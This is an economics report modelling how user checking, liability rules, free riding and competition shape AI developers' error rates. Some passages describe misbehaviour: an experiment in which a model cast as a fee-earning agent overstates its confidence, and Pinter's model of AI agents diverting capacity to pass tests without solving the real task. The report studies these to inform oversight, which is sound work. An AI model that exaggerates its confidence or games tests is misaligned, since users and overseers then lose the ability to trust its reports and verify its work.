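Inspectors in Higashida's experiment checked less when checks cost more, and the continuous model predicts the same for users, so a fall in k will probably raise checking. The laboratory evidence gives less support to the prediction that errors stay at 2.5% when accuracy becomes cheaper. That prediction requires producers to ignore a change in their own payoffs, but the thieves in Leipzig responded to changes in theirs.

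## What pushes AI developers towards accuracy

The checking rates in the AI model depend on the assumption that a developer loses $1 whenever a user catches a fault and nothing when the user misses one. Real developers can lose money either way. A customer may cancel after finding a mistake, or sue because she didn't find it in time. These losses affect checking differently, so a forecast has to separate them.

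### What an error costs the developer

As before, F is the developer's loss from a fault that a user catches. Let M be its loss from a fault that she misses. Users check a share c of outputs and a check reveals a share d of faults, so the average fault costs the developer

cdF + (1 − cd)M.

With the numbers used so far, if the average fault costs the developer $0.20, a developer that can choose any error rate stops at the checking threshold of 2.5%. This requires a quarter of users to check when M is zero, and fewer when M is larger.

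| Loss from a missed fault (M) | Checking rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25% | 2.5% |
| $0.05 | 20% | 2.5% |
| $0.10 | 14% | 2.5% |
| $0.20 | 0% | 2.5% |
| $0.50 | 0% | 1.6% |

A loss of 20 cents on each missed fault is therefore enough to eliminate checking. Someone who estimates F correctly but leaves out M could predict that a quarter of users check when none do.

To estimate the two numbers, one can go through the ways an error might cost the developer money and ask what triggers each.

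| Loss | Trigger | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Refund or cancellation after a check | A user catches the fault | F |
| Cancellation after damage | A user misses the fault and later traces the damage to it | M |
| Compensation for harm | A user misses the fault, and someone can prove that it did harm | M |
| Sales lost through published test results | A tester finds that the system makes more errors | F and M equally |

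For cancellations, F is the chance that a caught fault makes the customer leave, multiplied by the profit she would still have brought in. Suppose a subscriber brings in $5 of profit a month and would have stayed for another 20 months, for a total of $100. If one caught fault in a hundred makes a subscriber cancel, F is $1. A free user who brings in 10 cents a month for the same period is worth $2, so F is 2 cents. The developer's best error rate would then be about 9%, even if every free user checked everything. This assumes the developer can set accuracy separately for free users, as OpenAI did when it moved them to its cheapest model.

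The calculation should use profit rather than revenue, because a heavy user on a flat-rate subscription may cost more to serve than she pays. A developer that loses such a customer is better off.

### Who pays for harm

Ester Manna presented a model of liability in Toulouse in April 2026. In the full paper, by De Chiara and colleagues, an expert may verify an AI's advice before acting on it. In their worked example, the expert chooses between a safe course, which gains her 0, and a risky one, which gains her 4. In 30% of cases, the risky course also harms a client by 20 and the expert loses 4 in reputation. Reliable advice is always right, and unreliable advice is right half the time. Checking the advice lowers her payoff by 0.2 and exposes 80% of unreliable advice.

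An expert who has to pay for the harm checks the AI's output only when its reliability is intermediate, because a check is useful only if it can change her decision.

- **Reliable 50% of the time:** A third of checks expose the advice as unreliable, and each of these saves her from a choice that would lose 3.2 on average. A check therefore gains her about 1.07 and costs 0.2.
- **Reliable 95% of the time:** Only 3% of checks expose anything. The average gain is 0.09, less than the cost, so she follows the advice unchecked.
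- **Reliable 5% of the time:** Advice that passed a check would still be wrong so often that following it would lose her about 1.3. She takes the safe course whatever a check might find, so she doesn't pay for one.

If the developer pays for the harm instead, the expert risks only her reputation. She gains 4 from the risky course and can lose at most 4, so she follows a favourable recommendation without checking it. Under a third rule, conditional liability, the developer pays only if the expert checked.

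The table applies the example to two levels of freely available technology, one reliable 50% of the time and the other 80%. The joint gain is what the expert and the developer earn together after paying for harm, checks and improvements to the AI.

| Who pays for harm | Does the expert check? | Reliability, starting from 50% | Joint gain | Reliability, starting from 80% | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
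| Expert | Yes | 50% | 1.12 | 80% | 2.04 |
| Developer | No | 63% | 0.99 | 89% | 2.19 |
| Developer, if the expert checked | Yes | 53% | 1.19 | 82% | 2.10 |

The developer has no reason to improve accuracy that nobody sees when the expert pays. If the developer pays instead, it improves the AI but loses the benefit of the expert's checks. Making the expert pay is the better of these two rules while the free technology is less than about 65% reliable, and making the developer pay is better above that. De Chiara and colleagues prove generally that making the developer pay is better once the technology is good enough, because checks then add little and only a liable developer has a reason to improve it further.

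Conditional liability does well in the table, but it requires courts to establish both that the expert checked and what she found. If they can establish only that she checked, she can discover that the advice is unreliable, follow it anyway and leave the developer liable for the harm. The rule also makes the developer's effort depend on how good the checks are. Checks prevent 80% of the harm the developer would otherwise pay for, so it improves the AI by only a fifth as much as under full liability. If checks exposed 90% of unreliable advice, it would improve the AI by only a tenth as much.

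The result that a liable expert leaves the developer with no incentive depends on F being zero. In the paper, a developer whose error is caught before it does harm loses nothing, not even a customer. If F is $1 instead, liability on users improves accuracy because it makes them check at lower error rates. For example, if liability doubles a user's loss from a missed fault, L, from $50 to $100, the checking threshold falls from 2.5% to 1.25%, everyone checks, and the developer halves its error rate.

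### What the law makes developers pay

Compensation for harm adds to M only if claims succeed. Suppose a missed fault does $50 of damage and one victim in a thousand obtains full compensation from the developer. M is then 5 cents. If four in a thousand succeeded, M would be 20 cents, which is enough to end checking altogether in the first table. Rules about evidence affect how many claims succeed, so they can matter as much as the size of the damages.

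The European Commission proposed such rules in 2022, in the AI Liability Directive. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, claimants would have needed less evidence, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers, and under certain conditions courts would have presumed that the AI caused the harm. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the proposal, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records. It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

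The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. Recital 13, in the text Lexaris publishes, treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, so a victim doesn't have to prove fault, but it excludes information from the definition of a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable under the directive for harm to people but not for lost money. A developer could therefore pay heavily if its defective medical system injures a patient, but would probably pay nothing under this law for a chatbot's bad investment advice. The directive adds little to M for most everyday errors.

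This may change. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability act, and centre-right members replied that Europe needed less regulation and already had the AI Act, its general law on AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to use that law to demand information from companies that develop general-purpose AI, and to fine them. But a fine for poor safety practices differs from a payment for each wrong answer, and it has little effect on F or M.

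American law is less settled. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. De Chiara and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the protection extends to hallucinations, because an AI system draws on other people's material but produces the false statement itself.

Much of the responsibility falls on the people who use AI output in their work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews examples and concludes that responsibility appears to depend on how organisations and professionals verified the output. Warning users that the AI can make mistakes seems to offer an organisation only limited protection. This responsibility raises L for professional users, which gives them a reason to check, but it affects the developer only through F.

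Contracts can assign losses caused by AI to either the provider or the customer. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by its AI agent with the client. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright holders sued them over material its AI produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can act as a commitment, because customers know that a company that will have to pay for infringements has a reason to prevent them.

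A promise to pay is worth only what the customer could collect, which often depends on an insurer. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, studies this for professional firms that promise to compensate clients for AI errors they fail to catch. The same logic would apply to an insured developer. Suppose a firm pays 20% of each claim and its insurer pays the rest. If careful and careless firms pay the same premium, care saves the firm only 20% of the losses it prevents. If the insurer's audits reveal the firm's quality half of the time, and the insurer then sets a fair premium for that quality, care saves the firm 60% of those losses on average. Insurance therefore weakens F and M unless the insurer looks closely at what it insures. Bauer reports that general liability policies began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, while specialist AI policies appeared with limits in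 the tens of millions.

### Customers who leave

A developer with no legal liability for errors can still lose customers over them. Engin Iyidogan and Ali Ozkes model this in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, published in *Economics Letters* in September 2025. Resellers buy answers from an AI model, verify them with some level of effort, and sell them to users. If an answer turns out to be a hallucination, the user leaves for good.

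The reseller makes an effort only if

cost of effort ≤ δ × (h₀ − h) × V.

Here h₀ is the hallucination rate without verification and h is the rate with it. V is the value of the customer's future business, and δ is the weight the reseller gives to the next period relative to this one. The right-hand side is the expected value of the future business that verification saves.

In the paper's example, δ is 0.95 and the cheaper of two AI models hallucinates 20% of the time. One unit of effort costs the reseller 0.125 per answer and reduces that rate to 9.9%. The reseller will make this effort only if the customer's future business is worth at least 0.125/(0.95 × 0.101), or about 1.3. That requires a profit of about 0.19 on every answer. Since its costs are 0.175 per answer, its price is about 0.36.

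Competition can't remove this profit without also removing the effort. If a reseller undercut the price, customers could no longer trust it to verify, because it would have too little to lose. If future business has no value at all, resellers make no effort and compete only on price and on which AI model they use.

In the example, a low-stakes user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from a hallucination, while a high-stakes user gains 3 and loses 10. Resellers can buy a model that hallucinates 20% of the time for 0.05 per answer, or one that hallucinates 13% of the time for 0.30. When high-stakes users make up less than about 26% of the market, resellers buy the cheaper model and put more effort into verification. Above that share, they switch to the more accurate model. Developers' reward for accuracy therefore rises abruptly, because the more accurate model goes from no sales to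 the whole market at that point.

Effort rises with the share of high-stakes users but levels off at about 1.97. The cheaper model's hallucination rate is then 5% by the paper's formula, though the text gives a figure below 2%, which the formula doesn't support. The price at that point is about 0.87, almost exactly what the service is worth to a low-stakes user. Because the resellers sell one product to everybody, any further effort would drive those users away.

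Resellers in this market verify the answers and users never do, so a survey of users would miss the checking. Users still give resellers a reason to check because they recognise every hallucination after the fact, which makes F and M equal. That is a strong assumption. If users recognised only half of the hallucinations, the customer's future business would have to be worth twice as much, about 2.6, to justify the same effort from resellers. Also, few users can be leaving for good after one mistake, since most respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* had recently come across one.

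### What customers can see

Customers can punish errors only if they can tell a poor system from an unlucky one. In the model by Arghal and colleagues, this is harder when users already trust the agent, because they attribute its failures to bad luck. Honest reports of confidence are never an equilibrium in this model. A trusted agent keeps its reputation after a failure, so it exaggerates its confidence on every hard task. An agent that would lose its reputation after a failure exaggerates on only some hard tasks, unless it cares enough about its immediate fee. A good reputation can therefore reduce F.

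The language model that exaggerated in their experiment was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They also gave it real mathematics questions without telling it its chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when they simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, and by 19 points when it was playing the game. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

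The instructions described the model as a "strategic" agent that earned a fee whenever the user delegated a task. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do when it pursues revenue, and is weaker evidence about how commercial chatbots behave. A developer might unintentionally produce a similar effect by training a model to maximise use.

Exaggeration also affects the inspection game, because users may rely on confidence labels to decide what to check. In the earlier example, the system labelled a fifth of its answers uncertain, and users checked all of those and caught 54% of faults. Suppose the developer relabels half of the uncertain answers, chosen at random, as confident. The error rate among confident answers rises from 1% to 1.8%, still below the 2.5% threshold, so users still accept them unchecked. Users now catch only 27% of faults, which halves the developer's expected penalty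 although the system's accuracy has not changed.

Even honestly reported figures can mislead if they describe only the average. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies systems that do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. Users in his model know the system's average accuracy but not its accuracy on the task in front of them. He compares the system's knowledge to a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. Similarly, users' questions are more likely to fall in large gaps in the system's knowledge than in small ones.

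In the full model, the known points are scattered at random, which makes the expected error twice as large as a calculation from the average gap would give. Doubling the number of known points halves the expected error, but the gaps remain just as uneven relative to their average. Gans uses this to explain why benchmark scores can improve while surprising failures continue.

What a developer earns from accuracy also depends on whether users can tell good answers from bad ones. Users who can't will adopt the system only if its average error is below a limit that depends on their stakes, so a small improvement that leaves the error above that limit wins none of them. A user who could see how reliable each answer is would benefit from a much less accurate system, because she could use the good answers and ignore the rest. When the system is just accurate enough for the uninformed user to break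 even, the informed user gets about a third of the value of an error-free system. A developer might therefore gain more customers by showing where its system is reliable than by making it slightly more accurate on average. But the results of Arghal and colleagues suggest that users would have reason to doubt what the developer showed them.

### Would developers be accurate if nobody checked?

One can argue that user checks hardly matter, because developers compete for customers who compare published test results, and a system with a high error rate loses sales before any user has caught a mistake. Large companies also negotiate contracts and can test before they buy. A company that produces a million outputs a month could check 2,000 of them (0.2%) at random. If 2.5% of these were faulty, the company would know the true error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, far more precisely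 than someone who reads 100 answers. When a developer sells the same system to everybody, casual users also benefit from the accuracy that demanding customers insist on.

Some evidence suggests that buyers push AI developers towards accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that OpenAI often highlights accuracy when it announces new models, and that published comparisons rank language models by hallucination rate. A company would be unlikely to advertise accuracy if buyers didn't care about it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that companies disclose the risk of hallucinations in their corporate governance documents, which suggests that business customers have begun to treat AI errors as their own problem.

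But advertising a tool as accurate can reduce checking without reducing errors. According to the same paper, promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted invites users to treat its output as checked. A test result also describes the system only as the tester ran it, and the system may change afterwards. Between launches, for example, OpenAI has shortened its models' thinking time and changed which model free users get. Developers also know many of the public tests in advance, so they can prepare for them, much as Munich's fare dodgers could avoid inspectors they recognised. Large customers who draw their own secret samples avoid this problem, but their contracts may not cover the version that the public uses.

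This evidence shows that developers want to appear accurate and that they sometimes accept lower quality to save money, which both views would predict. None of it measures how much a developer's error rate responds to lost sales. Competition is probably strongest where a large customer can measure accuracy and switch suppliers, and weakest for free chatbots, whose users bring in little money and can't easily notice a change in accuracy.

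The two views predict different responses to cheaper checks. Suppose each error costs the developer 50 cents in lost sales, whether or not a user catches it. Competition then keeps errors at 1.6%, and nobody checks. If the cost of a check falls from $1 to $0.80, the checking threshold falls from 2.5% to 2% and nothing else changes. If the cost falls to $0.50, the threshold is 1.25%, about 38% of users start to check, and errors fall to 1.25%. Without the lost sales, errors would have fallen in both cases. An error rate that stays the same when checks become slightly cheaper is a sign that something other than user checks is keeping it low.

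## Many users who can rely on each other's checks

So far, this report has assumed that each AI output has a single user, who checks it for her own protection. But a team may rely on one AI-drafted report, and thousands of programmers may install the same AI-written code. Any of them might skip a check in the hope that someone else has done one, which economists call free riding.

One user's check can help others in two ways. It gives the developer a reason to be careful, because the developer doesn't know who will check. It can also reveal a particular error, which the checker can then tell the others about.

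The AI model already included the first kind of help. With the same numbers as before ($1 for a check that reveals 80% of faults, $50 for a missed fault, and error rates of 1% or 10%), a quarter of users check, and the rest get the same average error rate of 2.5% without paying for checks. If 26% of users checked, errors would fall to 1% and the average user's cost would fall from $1.25 to about $0.66 per output. But no single user can bring this about, so the error rate stays at 2.5% however many users there are.

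Warnings change this result, because a user who expects a warning has less reason to check.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which a single volunteer can provide a benefit for a whole group. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One phone call is enough to get it repaired, so any later call is wasted effort. If every driver expects another to call, the signal stays broken.

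Now suppose that n users share each AI output. They decide separately whether to check it, any check finds the same 80% of faults, and a checker who finds one warns everybody in time. Hold the error rate at 10% for the moment. If nobody else checks, a check saves a user 0.8 × 0.1 × $50 = $4 on average. If somebody else does, her own check saves nothing. When each of the others checks with probability c, she is indifferent if

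4(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1.

The chance that none of the others checks must therefore be 25%, however large the group is. With two users, each skips the check 25% of the time, so about 6% of outputs go unchecked. With a hundred users, each skips it 98.6% of the time, so the chance that nobody checks is 98.6% of 25%, or about 25%. Larger groups are more likely to leave an output unchecked, even though they could share the work of checking among more people.

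Diekmann also pointed out that the players do no better in this equilibrium than if each always volunteered. Here a user loses $2 per output on average, the same as she would on her own, and half of that loss comes from faults that no check can reveal. If a hundred users shared the cost of one check, each would lose only $1.01.

### When the developer responds

In the volunteer's dilemma, the error rate is fixed, just as the traffic signal is already broken. But a developer will skimp more on accuracy if groups leave outputs unchecked, which gives users more reason to check.

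Let the developer lose $1 when anyone in the group catches a fault. It doesn't matter to the developer which user checks, only whether somebody does. As before, skimping saves it 1.8 cents per output and adds nine faults per hundred outputs, so it is indifferent when the chance that somebody checks is 0.018/(0.8 × 0.09), or 25%. In terms of each user's checking rate, this means

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ = 0.25.

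Users are indifferent when the expected saving from a check equals its cost. At an error rate of e, this means

0.8 × 50 × e × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1.

The first equation determines how often each user checks, and the second then gives the error rate.

| Users sharing an output | Each user's checking rate, errors fixed at 10% | Chance that nobody checks, errors fixed at 10% | Each user's checking rate, developer responds | Chance that nobody checks, developer responds | Error rate, developer responds |
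|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 13% | 75% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 2.8% | 75% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% | 0.29% | 75% | 3.3% |

When the developer responds, free riding raises the error rate instead of the chance that nobody checks, because errors have to become common enough for users to keep checking. The increase is small compared with the fall in each user's checking rate. A user in a group of a hundred checks about one output in 350, compared with one in four for a single user. But together the group carries out 29 checks per hundred outputs, slightly more than the single user's 25.

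The error rate can't rise much further, even in an enormous group. Only 25% of outputs are checked by anyone, so a user can rely on others' checks at most a quarter of the time. Her own check is therefore worth at least three quarters of what it would be worth if she were alone, and errors need to rise by at most a third, to 3.33%, to make checking worthwhile. If the developer can choose any error rate, with the same cost curve as before, errors rise only to about 3.0%, and the chance that somebody checks falls to 17%.

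Users are slightly worse off when they can warn each other. Each still does only as well as if she checked every output herself, and the output now has more faults that checks don't reveal. With two levels of care, her average cost rises from $1.25 to as much as $1.33.

The limit on errors depends on how much the developer loses when one user catches a fault. If the developer loses only 30 cents, it takes full care only if somebody checks at least 83% of outputs. A single user would check that often, and the error rate would stay at 2.5%. But if five users shared each output, somebody would check only 82% of outputs even at an error rate of 10%, so the developer would always skimp and the error rate would be 10%. This could happen in a team whose members warn each other but never complain to the developer. If the developer instead loses $1 for every user who hears the warning, the error rate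 with ten users is only about 2.6%.

Users also have to judge correctly how much the others check. If each of ten users believed that the others each checked 10% of outputs, she would expect somebody else to check 61% of the time and would not check herself until the error rate passed 6.5%. The other assumptions about warnings matter less. If some warnings don't arrive, or if different checkers find different faults, each user has more reason to check and errors rise less.

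### How groups behave in experiments

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that, as a group grows, each member volunteers less often and the group is more likely to have no volunteer. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) reports that experiments usually confirm only the first prediction, and even that one sometimes fails. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), subjects played one round in groups of three to about a hundred. Volunteering did not fall steadily as groups grew, and a higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups.

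Large groups may do better than predicted partly because some people like to volunteer. Bergstrom and colleagues gave a $10 bonus to everyone in a group except one unlucky member. Any of the others could help that person by giving up a small amount, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Some subjects offered at the first possible moment, although waiting would have let somebody else pay. When helping cost $1, 22% did this anonymously and 36% when the researchers promised to identify the donor publicly. When helping cost $4, the shares were 15% and 19%.

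If 15% of users always checked, four in five groups of ten would contain such a person. That is far more than the 25% needed to keep the developer careful, so errors would fall to 1% and nobody else would need to check. But checking AI output every day is harder than giving up a few dollars in a laboratory, and the share of eager volunteers fell as helping became more expensive.

Groups can also rely on the member who finds checking easiest. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018), subjects could pay to punish someone who had broken a norm. When everyone faced the same cost, people in larger groups were less willing to punish. When one member had a lower cost, groups tended to leave the punishing to that person without discussing it.

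In the AI model, the developer's response makes this the only equilibrium if the difference in costs is large enough. Suppose one of ten users can check for 50 cents and the others still pay $1. She then checks a quarter of outputs, the others never check, and the error rate falls to her threshold of 1.25%. Another user would be willing to check only if at least one of those paying $1 checked half of all outputs. The developer would then take full care, so nobody would want to pay $1 for a check. Inexpert users may therefore be safer in a group with one expert than they would be alone.

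*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* describes an experiment that combined free riding with a strategic offender. One member of each group of four could steal half of what the other three had. Any victim could then pay to restore everybody's money, and in the second half of the experiment this also penalized the thief. The researchers concluded that the desire to punish, money and unspoken coordination all promoted cooperation. But the victims knew when a theft had happened, so they never paid to investigate an honest person. Users of AI have to decide whether to check before they know whether there is a fault, so they are less willing to check when faults are rarer.

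The difficulty of the check also matters. In Ginzburg's model, people in a social network choose how hard to search for a fact, and anyone who finds it tells everybody connected to them. With more connections, more people might find the fact, but each person searches less. If most successful searches succeed quickly, the extra searchers outweigh the reduced effort and people end up better informed. They end up worse informed if success usually takes a long effort. Connections make no difference if every extra minute of searching is equally likely to succeed and takes the same effort.

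Ginzburg uses this to explain why larger groups don't reliably fail in experiments, since even a simple task takes some attention and can go wrong. Under the model, shared checking of AI output should work better for an invented citation than for a subtle mistake in a long argument. But the model treats the facts as given, so it doesn't predict which mistakes a developer would then allow.

### Fake news and the quality of what people share

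One person's check can also help others when no two people see the same item. *Misinformation in Social Media* (Cisternas and Vásquez, 2022), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, models a platform on which producers choose whether to make fake news and users choose whether to verify an item before sharing it. Users gain from sharing true items and lose from sharing false ones. Those who verify share only true items, so a higher proportion of the items other people see are true. Producers earn money from views, so they make more fake news when more users share without verifying.

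Suppose 20% of new items are false, half of users share everything without verifying, and the other half verify first. If items circulate for two periods, as in the model, about 16% of the items in circulation are false. Users can't tell which items someone has already verified, but they all benefit from the lower share of false items.

Checking an AI answer is more useful when errors are common. By contrast, a platform user who would otherwise share nothing gains from verifying an item only if it is true, so she verifies only when false items are rare enough. If they are very rare, she may do better to share without verifying. More verification by others makes false items rarer, so it can lead some people who used to share nothing to start verifying, and lead others to stop.

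When the first effect is strong enough, the same amount of fake news production can lead to a lot of verification, some, or none, depending on what users expect of each other. Users are best off in the equilibrium with the most verification, although it also has the most fake news production. Because the mix of news is better there, more users share without verifying, which makes fake news more profitable.

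Cisternas and Vásquez find that even in that equilibrium, users verify less than the amount that would maximise users' average welfare per item, because they ignore the benefit to the next reader. In their model, the problem would disappear if the platform labelled every item that a user had verified as true, because verified items would no longer affect how much users trusted the rest.

Making verification easier leads to more verification and fewer false items in the equilibrium with the most verification, but to less verification and more false items in the intermediate one. This happens in the intermediate equilibrium because some users must remain indifferent between verifying an item and not sharing it. If a user gains 2 from sharing a true item and loses 1 by verifying, they are indifferent only when half of all items are false. If the loss from verifying falls to 0.80, 60% must be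 false. Intermediate equilibria of this type are usually unstable, so this effect may seldom last in practice. It still shows that the developer model's prediction that easier checks reduce errors depends on users gaining from the faults they find.

### Firms that bear only part of the harm

Firms that use AI may also leave checking to each other. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that when one firm verifies AI output, it creates tools, precedents and safety knowledge that help every other firm. In their model, a firm verifies until the cost of a little more equals the part of the prevented harm that it would have borne itself, so a firm that bears none of the harm does no verification. If each extra unit of verification prevents the same amount of harm, and its cost rises in proportion to how much the firm already does, a firm that bears a quarter of the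 harm does a quarter of the verification that would be best for society.

The formula has no separate term for the help that firms give each other, and a firm that bore all of the harm would verify the right amount, so the result is mainly about weak liability. Catalini and colleagues also take the AI's output quality as given at this point, so the shortfall appears as too little checking.

In the developer model, errors can rise much more when users bear only part of the harm than when they free ride. If a user bears only a quarter of the $50 loss, her checking threshold rises from 2.5% to 10%, and the developer can let errors rise that far. Relying on others' warnings raised errors only to 3.3%, even in an enormous group. So someone worried about too little checking should find out who bears the losses before counting how many people share the output.

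Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to verify AI, because the two systems may have the same blind spots. If every user checks with the same AI tool, a second check adds almost nothing to the first, and the faults the tool misses reach everybody. This case fits the assumption that all checkers find the same faults.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes unchecked use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Two people each choose between checking the AI's output when necessary and accepting it unchecked to save effort. Each does best by accepting while the other checks, and worst by checking while the other accepts. Both would prefer that both check rather than neither, but accepting is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so neither checks.

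This is more pessimistic than the volunteer's dilemma, in which a user wants to check if she knows nobody else will. Which game applies depends on how much of the loss the user bears. At an error rate of 10%, a check prevents $4 of harm on average and costs $1. A user who bears more than a quarter of the harm would check if she were the only one who could. A user who bears less would never check, as Hila describes, even though a check would save the group more than it costs. Her description probably fits an employee who passes AI-written work to a client better than a person who asks about her own tax return.

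Hila assumes this ranking of outcomes and doesn't measure it. Hila also suggests that people might escape the dilemma because they can discuss what they expect of each other in small groups, and institutions can require disclosure or audits and penalise careless use. Hila expects this to be harder in large populations, where one person's care makes little difference and careful users may fall behind those who produce more with less effort. Even there, a minority who value accuracy or understanding may keep checking.

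### Can firms check too much?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper from November, Pinter (2026) reaches a different conclusion about firms that supervise their own AI agents. In the model, firms give agents computing capacity. An agent may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task that earns it an apparent success, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. Owners can pay for verification that makes this less rewarding. For example, hidden tests make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for software that doesn't do what the firm needs.

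When one firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and the firm wants more workers. When all firms verify more, they compete for a fixed number of workers and wages rise. Higher wages make the agents' useful work less profitable, and because the agents in this model care about profit as well as apparent success, they go back to diverting some capacity. Each owner therefore gets less from verification than she expected when she took wages as given. If this were the only effect on others, a small cut in verification by all firms would make people better off.

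But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. An owner's verification slightly reduces that risk for everyone, but she takes the risk as given, which leads her to buy too little. Pinter finds that either effect can be larger, so owners may buy too little verification or too much.

The disagreement with Catalini and colleagues comes from how one firm's verification affects other firms. In their model, it gives the others useful knowledge and reduces harm that the firm wouldn't have paid for. In Pinter's, an owner already gains from her own agent's extra output, while the rise in wages makes other owners' verification less effective. If firms could hire more workers without raising wages, Pinter's reason for thinking they might verify too much would disappear. If the common loss were large enough, his model, like theirs, would imply too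 little verification.

To get a sense of the sizes, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values. With their central answers, agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. These are guesses by AI systems about hypothetical firms, so they can't show which effect is larger in practice.

Neither of Pinter's two effects is a reason for chatbot users to check less. Someone who checks an answer about her holiday doesn't raise anybody's wages, and if her check affects other users at all, it helps them. Too much verification is more plausible among companies that run many agents and compete for the same engineers.

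Even for those companies, Pinter finds that people would be better off if all firms moved a little spending from AI capacity to verification, including in cases where adding verification on top of existing capacity would not help. Better control would make up for the lost capacity, so useful output would stay about the same. The agents would also divert less, and the risk of a common loss would fall.

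## How accuracy, checking and developer effort change together over time

The models of AI use discussed so far compare equilibria, in which users and developers have already adapted to each other. In practice, each side reacts to what the other was doing some time ago. Suppose a developer releases a more accurate system. Users find fewer mistakes, so they check less. The developer then loses less from the remaining mistakes and has less reason to put effort into accuracy, so errors rise again. Users may not notice for months, or at all if checking was the only way they found errors.

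### What better technology does to the equilibrium

In the earlier example, the developer chooses between two levels of care. Skimping saves it 1.8 cents per output (g), and users' checking threshold is an error rate of 2.5%. Suppose better technology now reduces the error rates for both levels of care but leaves g unchanged.

| Errors when skimping / with full care | Checking rate | Skimping rate | Error rate | Faults that reach users | User's average cost |
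|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 1% | 25% | 17% | 2.5% | 2.0% | $1.25 |
| 5% / 0.5% | 50% | 44% | 2.5% | 1.5% | $1.25 |
| 3% / 0.3% | 83% | 81% | 2.5% | 0.8% | $1.25 |
| 2% / 0.2% | 0% | 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | $1.00 |

Checking rises at first. In the second row, skimping adds 4.5 faults per hundred outputs instead of nine, so users have to catch twice the share of those faults to outweigh the developer's saving, which is unchanged. The developer also skimps more often, because skimped output now has fewer faults, and the average error rate stays at the threshold.

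Users stop checking once even careless output has an error rate below 2.5%, because the benefit of a check is then too small to justify it, whatever the developer does. From then on, the developer never takes full care, and the error rate settles at 2%. Between the third and fourth rows, the technology improves, but the share of outputs whose faults reach users more than doubles. Users are still better off on average, because what they save by not checking outweighs their losses from the extra faults.

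In this version of the model, people check heavily just before they stop checking altogether, so a forecaster who expects checking to decline steadily as AI improves could be badly wrong.

The rise in checking depends on g staying the same. If the saving from skimping shrinks in proportion to the error rates, a quarter of users check until careless output passes the threshold, and then they all stop. If the developer can choose any error rate, checking declines smoothly as accuracy takes less effort to achieve. It still ends if the technology available to the developer without effort has an error rate below 2.5%.

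When checking ends, users lose $1.00 per output instead of $1.25. The result is still wasteful, because full care would cost the developer 1.8 cents more per output and save users 90 cents, but the developer can't charge for care that nobody can see.

Not checking can do real harm if a missed fault costs more than users believe. At an error rate of 2%, a check is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than $62.50, only a quarter above the assumed $50. If the true figure is $200, users lose $4.00 per output when they don't check, compared with $1.80 if they check everything. Even universal checking would no longer make the developer careful, because skimping adds only 1.8 faults per hundred outputs. The expected penalty is therefore at most 1.4 cents, less than the 1.8 cents saved. Users are most likely to underestimate the cost of a missed fault when the damage is rare but severe, or appears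 long after they accept the output, as with a security hole in software.

Growing use can also outweigh a falling error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

### Why the two rates circle the equilibrium

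The table shows the equilibrium where the two sides would settle, if they settle at all. Ishikawa and Fontanari study how they might get there, using populations of offenders and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. The crime rate and the inspection rate then move around the equilibrium without approaching it.

We can apply the same rule to users and developers. For the first row of the table, we assume that both sides adjust at similar speeds and that the error rate starts at 1.5%.

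| Stage | Error rate | Checking rate | Who has a reason to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 25% | Users, who check less because they find few faults |
| 2 | 2.5% | 9% | Developers, who skimp more because users catch few faults |
| 3 | 4.1% | 25% | Users, who check more because faults are common |
| 4 | 2.5% | 49% | Developers, who take more care because users catch many faults |

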